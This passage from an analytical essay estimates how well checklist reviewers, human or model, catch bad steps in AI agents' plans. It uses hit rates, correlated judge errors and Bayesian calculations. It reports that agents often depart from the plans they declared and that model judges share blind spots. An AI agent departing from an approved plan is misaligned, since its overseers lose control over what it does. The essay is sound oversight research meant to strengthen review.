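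All of these studies judge a model's predictions against an expert's worksheet, an expert's opinion or a set of prepared answers, not against errors or accidents that later occurred. A real hazard that the expert overlooked may therefore count as a false alarm, as with Net-HARMS. The older studies of SHERPA and TAFEI had faults, but they used a record of what customers and pilots did. Most of the models tested are several generations old, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

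### How the method of comparison affects agreement between models

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that makes a model work through STPA. For every control action, the tool creates a slot for each of four ways the action could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot with a specific danger or an explanation of why that type doesn't apply, so it can't skip any. SHERPA handles error modes in much the same way.

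Different models still produce different lists. With models from five vendors, the tool identified between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, a result Tetteh and colleagues call stable. Some of the range may come from differences between the systems, but if two models listed 45 and 183 actions for the same system, at most a quarter of the longer list could match the shorter one.

Their first way of comparing analyses reported 100 percent disagreement whenever models used different names for the same controller. They replaced it with Jaccard similarity, which applies the any-two agreement calculation to the words in two descriptions. The tool ignores common words such as "the" and counts a similarity of 0.4 or above as a match. It can therefore match descriptions of opposite errors. "Operator opens valve late" and "operator opens valve early" share three of their five distinct words,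 which gives a similarity of 0.6. It can also miss a match when two descriptions of the same error share no words, as with "crew forgets landing gear" and "pilot leaves wheels up".

A second program that compares meanings produced match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher than matching by shared words did. Such a program can also match statements with opposite meanings, and Tetteh and colleagues treat its result as an upper bound. The same pair of analyses could therefore seem to agree poorly or well depending on the matching method, as happens when people match usability problems by hand.

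### Whether a model gives the same verdict twice

Repeating a question is a cleaner test of consistency for a model than for a person, because a person who reviews a plan twice may remember the first verdict, while a model that starts a new conversation doesn't. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (Broadwater, 2026) describes sending a model identical prompts many times to look for occasional failures, including unsafe answers and inconsistent refusals.

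Repetition matters because a single trial will usually miss an occasional failure. If a model overlooks a certain bad step in one run out of 20, then by the rule of three a tester would need about 60 runs to be reasonably sure of seeing the problem. Broadwater tests models that answer users, not models that judge plans, but a reviewer model can fail intermittently too.

There is some evidence that the quality of language models' hazard analysis varies between runs. Synergen OG's *AI in HAZOP* summarises a 2026 pilot study in which models analysed safety-critical scenarios three times. The rate of successful responses could stay stable while hazard identification scores changed and reasoning about causes was unpredictable. This is a consultancy's account of someone else's research, and three runs are too few to measure the variation well.

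Tetteh and colleagues made their results repeatable by fixing the random seed and the temperature, the settings that control chance in a model's output. This helps with auditing because others can reproduce the analysis. But it shows only that the same input gives the same output, and the model may still change its verdict if someone rewords the plan. To measure the kind of reliability that matters to a reviewer, researchers would need to present the same plan in several wordings and count how often the verdict changes.

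Tetteh and colleagues report that chance misled them in an early experiment. The tool appeared to improve suddenly and cover every principle they were looking for, but the improvement disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings. Anyone who compares two prompts by running each once risks the same mistake.

Some studies use one model to judge another's work, and these model judges vary in how well they agree with other judges. Tetteh and colleagues found a kappa of 0.39 between a model judge and their own program, which looks for set phrases. They also cite earlier work in which model judges agreed with people about 80 percent of the time. That corresponds to a kappa of 0.6 if the judges chose between two answers and would have agreed half the time by chance. Searching for set phrases is a crude standard, so the lower kappa may reflect errors by the program, the model judge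 or both.

A panel of models did better in medicine. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), panels of human experts scored diagnoses, and a panel of models and a second human panel then each rescored some of them. For safety, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the original experts' scores, compared with 0.29 for the second human panel. The models were also closer to the original experts on the other three scales. But the second human panel's figures are imprecise because it scored only 30 cases, while the models scored 300. The study also measured agreement with experts about finished diagnoses and had no record of which plans had gone wrong.

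### Checklists for model reviewers

Software reviewers did no better with a checklist than without one, but a model might use a list differently because it doesn't get bored or skip to the end. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi et al., 2025) tested checklists with models that judge text. Checklists tended to help when the model compared two answers and used a list only for selected cases. The benefit was less consistent when the model scored a single answer.

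A plan reviewer usually has only one plan to judge, which is the situation where checklists helped less reliably. The agent could write two plans for the reviewer to compare. This could help the reviewer choose the better plan, but comparing them would not reveal a bad step that appears in both.

Tetteh and colleagues gave their tool 21 specific principles, such as making safety constraints measurable and not inventing regulations. Its average safety score on 20 adversarial test items rose from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect. The scores measured how safely the tool responded, not how many hazards it found.

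More instructions didn't always produce a more complete analysis. In another experiment, Tetteh and colleagues varied only the principles and counted how many of eight hazards of AI safety tools, such as a failure to keep records, appeared in the analysis. The analysis produced without any principles included the most. They think these hazards come up naturally when a model analyses an AI tool. It is also possible that a long list of rules draws the model's attention away from everything else, much as a list of error modes can limit what a human analyst considers.

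### Mistakes that models share

Using two models as reviewers helps most when they miss different problems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined several hundred models and found substantial overlap in their errors. In one set of results, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

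*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found a similar trend, with models' mistakes becoming more alike as the models became more capable. It also found that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Neither paper tested plan review, where the overlap could be smaller. A reviewer's verdict on a step is simpler than a multiple-choice answer, so the useful figure would be how often two models overlook the same bad step.

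Even a moderate overlap in the bad steps that two reviewers miss would make the second reviewer less valuable. Two models that each miss 30 percent of bad steps would both miss 9 percent if their misses were independent, but 15 percent if the second missed half of the steps that the first missed.

Capability also mattered in the STPA experiment. When analysing the tool's own design, the stronger pair of models produced 18 of the 21 behavioural principles and all eight governance principles, while the weaker pair produced 12 and three. Tetteh and colleagues had written those principles with the help of the same method, so this isn't an independent test of hazard finding. The result suggests that a team might do better with one strong reviewer than with two weak ones, but both models in the stronger pair came from Anthropic, and the experiment did not examine whether a more varied pair would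 have found more.

A review can also rely on a model similar to the one that wrote the plan without anyone noticing. In the writing experiment, GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the questions meant to help people criticise them. If it misunderstood a task when writing the plan, it might misunderstand the task again when listing the plan's assumptions, and the options would then omit the one assumption worth questioning.

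## What the figures imply for reviewing an AI plan by checklist

Harris and colleagues gave their engineers a correct task analysis of a normal landing, but someone reviewing an AI agent's plan has no correct version to start from. If the plan lists the wrong supplier for a payment, an agent that follows it perfectly will still pay that supplier. A SHERPA hit rate therefore doesn't directly estimate how many bad steps a plan reviewer would find.

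Bad steps can be common in AI plans. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), four language models attempted planning problems that take 2 to 30 actions and failed to reach the goal in most cases. The most common fault was an action that was impossible at that point, such as walking through a door that is still locked.

### Whether the hit rates carry over

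In SHERPA, "omitted" means that someone might skip a step listed in the task analysis. It doesn't prompt the analyst to look for steps missing from the plan, so a plan reviewer needs other questions. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a model checks its own next step against six types of error: the step doesn't serve the user's request, ends the task too early, breaks a constraint, contains a logical flaw, misuses a tool, or relies on something that doesn't exist. These suit plan review better than SHERPA's modes, but none of the SHERPA validation studies tested a list like this.

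Peer review is a closer comparison, because the reviewer judges a text with no correct version beside it. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* three papers, each with nine major errors deliberately inserted. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 errors in the three papers, or 29 to 33 percent, and short training courses made little difference. The engineers who predicted pilots' errors found more than half. However, the *BMJ* reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may see little reason to report a third.

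Another reason a plan should be harder to review than a landing is that the agent may not follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents carried out the steps of their own plans in order, allowing for extra actions in between. On three of the four test sets, agents did so in 12 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the model. (The abstract gives 22 to 45 percent, which leaves out the lowest result in the table.) On web tasks, one model followed 66 percent of its shortest plans but only 5 percent of those with more than ten steps. Longer plans offer more chances to depart from the order, and an agent may do better by departing from a bad plan. But a reviewer who approves 40 steps can't assume that the agent will carry them out. Software that holds the agent to its plan would fix this, and in the same study it also raised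 the success rate on simulated household tasks from 48 to 92 percent.

A long plan may also tire the reviewer. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 106 developers review five short files of code, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. Swapping the two files made no difference to one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64 percent lower when its file came last. If a reviewer had a 55 percent chance of finding a bad step at the start of a plan, the same drop in odds would reduce that chance to 31 percent at the end.

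Airlines fly the same approach thousands of times, so a list of likely errors stays useful, and pilots can report which ones occurred. An agent may carry out a plan only once, in which case there is no record of past errors to consult during the review or to check the reviewer's predictions against. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's action sequences and failures in advance, because developers build agents to be flexible.

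Differences in domain knowledge could help or hinder reviewers. The person who asked for the plan usually knows what it should achieve, whereas the engineers weren't pilots. But people also delegate tasks that they don't understand well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. The participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39 percent. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates varied even more by task, from 8 to 75 percent.

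An AI plan is easier to review in some ways. The reviewer can ask the agent why it included a step, request a second plan for comparison, or try a doubtful step on a copy of the data. Software can check some preconditions automatically. Several of SHERPA's error modes for physical actions, such as turning the wrong one of two similar knobs, hardly apply to agents.

A person reading an unfamiliar plan would probably have a hit rate below 55 percent, while a good model with a narrow task may exceed it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which a model that criticised plans found up to 90 percent of the errors without a false alarm.

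### A plan with 40 steps

Suppose a plan has 40 steps, two of them bad. A reviewer flags each bad step with a probability of 0.55 and each sound step with a probability of 0.19, close to the average engineer's rates in the first session of the landing study. On average:

bad steps found = 2 × 0.55 = 1.1

sound steps flagged = 38 × 0.19 = 7.2

chance of finding both bad steps = 0.55² = 0.30

This is only an illustration, because it applies the engineers' rates to whole steps, while those rates are for one error mode at one step. If the reviewer checked ten modes at every step, with a 0.19 probability of a false alarm on each, 88 percent of the sound steps would receive at least one flag (1 − 0.81¹⁰).

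Even without that complication, only about one flag in eight marks a bad step. If a second reviewer works independently and the team keeps every flag from both, the chance of finding both bad steps rises to 64 percent, but the team also flags about 13 sound steps.

Independence is a strong assumption, particularly for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges who would provide as much information:

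effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

If the correlation between judges is 0.391, any number of them is equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391). In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and choosing models from different families did not remove the shared errors.

A correlation of this size between the two plan reviewers would raise the chance that both miss a given bad step from 0.20 to 0.30 (0.45² + 0.391 × 0.55 × 0.45). There may also be bad steps that neither reviewer could ever recognise, perhaps because the shared checklist has no item for them. If these made up 30 percent of bad steps, each reviewer would have to find 79 percent of the rest to keep an overall hit rate of 0.55.

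| Reviewers | Bad steps found, of two | Chance of finding both | Sound steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.1 | 30% | 7 |
| Two, independent | 1.6 | 64% | 13 |
| Two, with errors correlated at 0.391 | 1.4 | 49% | 11 |
| Two, both blind to 30% of bad steps | 1.3 | 45% | 13 |

In the last row, a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would raise the chance of finding both bad steps to only 49 percent. A different kind of reviewer would probably help more. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that people and models flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers. This doesn't prove they found different errors, since they could have raised different false alarms.

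### When bad steps are rare

Two bad steps in every plan would be a poor record for an agent in regular use. If 100 plans of 40 steps contained only ten bad steps, each in a different plan, a reviewer with the engineers' rates would find five or six of the bad steps and flag about 760 sound ones. Examining each flag for two minutes would take about 25 hours. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right, and most people would stop reading them carefully long before the end.

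The false alarm rate then matters a great deal, as a small experiment illustrates. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model solve 100 mathematics problems and compared two ways of reviewing its answers. Reviewing its own work, the model rejected 85 percent of the wrong answers and 35 percent of the right ones. A model from another family rejected 56 percent of the wrong answers and 2 percent of the right ones. The table applies these rates to the 100 plans.

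| Reviewer | SI | Bad steps found, of 10 | Sound steps flagged, of 3,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' rates | 0.68 | 5.5 | 758 |
| Same model as the writer | 0.75 | 8.5 | 1,381 |
| Model from another family | 0.77 | 5.6 | 77 |

The two model reviewers have almost the same SI, but one flags 18 times as many sound steps as the other. The comparison is rough because the reviewers judged whole answers rather than steps. Also, 16 percent of the other family's reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, which lowered both of its rates.

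False flags can also damage a plan. The model that reviewed its own work wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. It then changed three of them, making all three wrong. The other 15 stayed correct only because the model returned the same answer despite the criticism. In the study by He and colleagues, some people who edited correct plans also made them worse.

### The value of a clean review

A reviewer with a false alarm rate of 0.19 would leave a sound 40-step plan unmarked only about once in 4,600 reviews (0.81⁴⁰). A review with no marks is therefore better evidence that this reviewer skipped the work than that the plan is sound.

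It is more useful to call a review clean if someone examined every flag and found no bad step among them. Let p be the chance, before the review, that the plan contains one bad step, and m the chance that the review misses it. Assuming that whoever examines the flags always judges them correctly, Bayes' rule gives

chance that a bad step remains = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

With p at 0.10 and m at 0.45, this is 0.045/0.945, or 4.8 percent.

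| Chance of a bad step before review | After one clean review | After two independent reviewers | After two who share the 30% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 17% | 25% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Even after a clean review, most of the reassurance comes from the record of the plan's author. If half of an agent's plans contain a bad step and the reviewer misses 45 percent of bad steps, almost a third of the plans that pass one review still contain one. If the agent rarely makes mistakes, the risk after a clean review is small mostly because it was already small. An organisation that doesn't know p, the share of plans with a bad step, can still say that a clean review multiplies the odds of a bad step by m, the reviewer's miss rate. A 45 percent miss rate therefore roughly halves the odds. With the 90 percent hit rate that the survey mentions, a clean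 review would reduce a prior risk of 10 percent to about 1 percent.

Better agents may also make errors that are harder to spot. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), a checker looked for the first wrong action by agents operating a phone. It found 70 percent of one small model's errors but only 38 percent of a larger model's, and the paper suggests that weaker models make cruder errors. Suppose an organisation replaces an agent that puts a bad step in half its plans with one that does so in a tenth. If the hit rate drops from 70 to 38 percent, the chance that a plan contains a bad step after a review finds none falls from 23 to 6 percent. It would have fallen to 3 percent if the errors had stayed as easy to find.

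The reviewer's confidence adds little evidence that a plan is sound when the review finds no problems. When participants in the coding experiment left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. Time spent seems more informative, since they took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. But part of the extra time may have gone into the repair, so a rule that every review must last ten minutes might achieve nothing.

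Unanimous agreement among reviewers is also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected from nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

### How an organisation can measure its own reviews

All these calculations use rates from other tasks. An organisation can measure its own rates by planting bad steps in sound plans and sending them through the normal review, without telling the reviewers which plans were altered. It must then remove the planted steps before any agent receives the plan.

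The share of planted steps that reviewers find is an estimate of their hit rate. About 95 planted steps are enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points. Finding 11 of 20 would be consistent with a true hit rate from about 34 to 74 percent. These figures assume that each planted step is an independent test, so an organisation that uses only a few reviewers or plans needs more planted steps.

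A reviewer should get credit only for identifying the actual fault, since someone who flags many steps will flag some of the faulty ones by chance. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* counts a detection only if the comment quotes the altered passage and describes the inserted error. Flags on other steps also need checking, because the original plan may have had faults that no one noticed.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Copying them from the agent's real mistakes and placing them at different points in the plan reduces this problem. They should also be rare. Reviewers who find planted errors every day will presumably look harder, and the measured hit rate will then apply only while the planting continues. There is a hint of this in the coding experiment, where participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but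 only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but any extra alertness seems to have worn off quickly.

Repeated blind review measures consistency. The organisation sends the same plan to another reviewer, or to the same one some weeks later, and compares the steps they flag. Comparing only the verdicts can be misleading. In the 40-step example, two independent reviewers would almost always agree that the plan needs changes, because each would flag at least one step. Yet they would agree on only two of the roughly 15 steps that either flagged.

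Something similar happens at scientific conferences. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, examined an experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees reached the same decision on 77 percent of the papers, but only 34 percent of the reviewers' criticisms also came up in the other committee. Liu and colleagues estimate that one reviewer raises about 6 percent of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would raise. They also used a language model to check concrete criticisms against the papers, and it classified 18 percent as clearly wrong.

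Following up approved plans shows what the reviews missed. Someone has to examine a random sample of completed runs, including those that seemed to go well, because a wrong payment may go unnoticed for months. If none of 60 sampled plans contains a bad step, then by the rule of three the rate among approved plans could still be as high as 5 percent. Combining follow-up with planted steps also gives an estimate of p, the share of plans with a bad step before review. If 2 percent of approved plans contain a bad step and reviewers miss 45 percent of planted ones, p is about 4 percent.

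*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives an example of such a record. In three experiments, the log recorded who introduced, noticed and fixed each error. Between 8 and 18 percent of all corrections came from the human catching someone else's error. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. A log like this omits errors that nobody noticed, so it can't replace planted steps. But it would gradually give plan reviewers the record of past errors they lack, and better checklist items as a result.

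### Prompts and gates

Part of the benefit of a checklist may come from telling the reviewer what to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, review code with two security flaws. Those asked to focus on security were about eight times as likely to find the flaws as those given no special instruction. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when tailored to the flaws in the code.

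A similar instruction helped language models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026). Two models found 12 percent of known errors in manuscripts, and 22 percent when the prompt emphasised verification, so they still missed most of the errors.

A shared list can also make reviewers more consistent. Liu and colleagues built checklists from criticisms in past reviews and tested them with language models acting as reviewers. For committees of three, the checklist reduced the error in a paper's score by 58 percent at one conference and 21 percent at another. They defined error as distance from the average score that a large pool of reviewers would give without the checklist, so small committees came closer to the pool's average, which could itself be wrong. They also warn that whatever the list omits can bias every reviewer in the same direction, like the shared blind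 spot in the earlier example.

These results support using a checklist as a reminder for the reviewer. It takes little effort, can prompt questions about a missing step or an unstated assumption, and leaves a record of what the reviewer considered. The items should come from errors the agent has made, and the reviewer should also write down any concern that fits none of them.

The case is much weaker for letting an agent carry out any plan that passes the checklist, with no other check. At the rates in the example, one reviewer would miss nearly half of the bad steps, and the agent might not follow the approved plan. Completing a checklist may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors in the agent's work faster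 and made them more confident in their decisions, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Other safeguards don't depend on a reviewer noticing the bad step in advance. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* recommends software that blocks impossible actions, which would deal with the most frequent fault it found. Such software wouldn't block an action that is possible but unwise. For actions that can't be undone, an organisation can require a person to confirm just before the agent acts. If every reviewer has missed that the plan names the wrong supplier, this gives someone another chance to notice, with the supplier's name and the amount on the screen.
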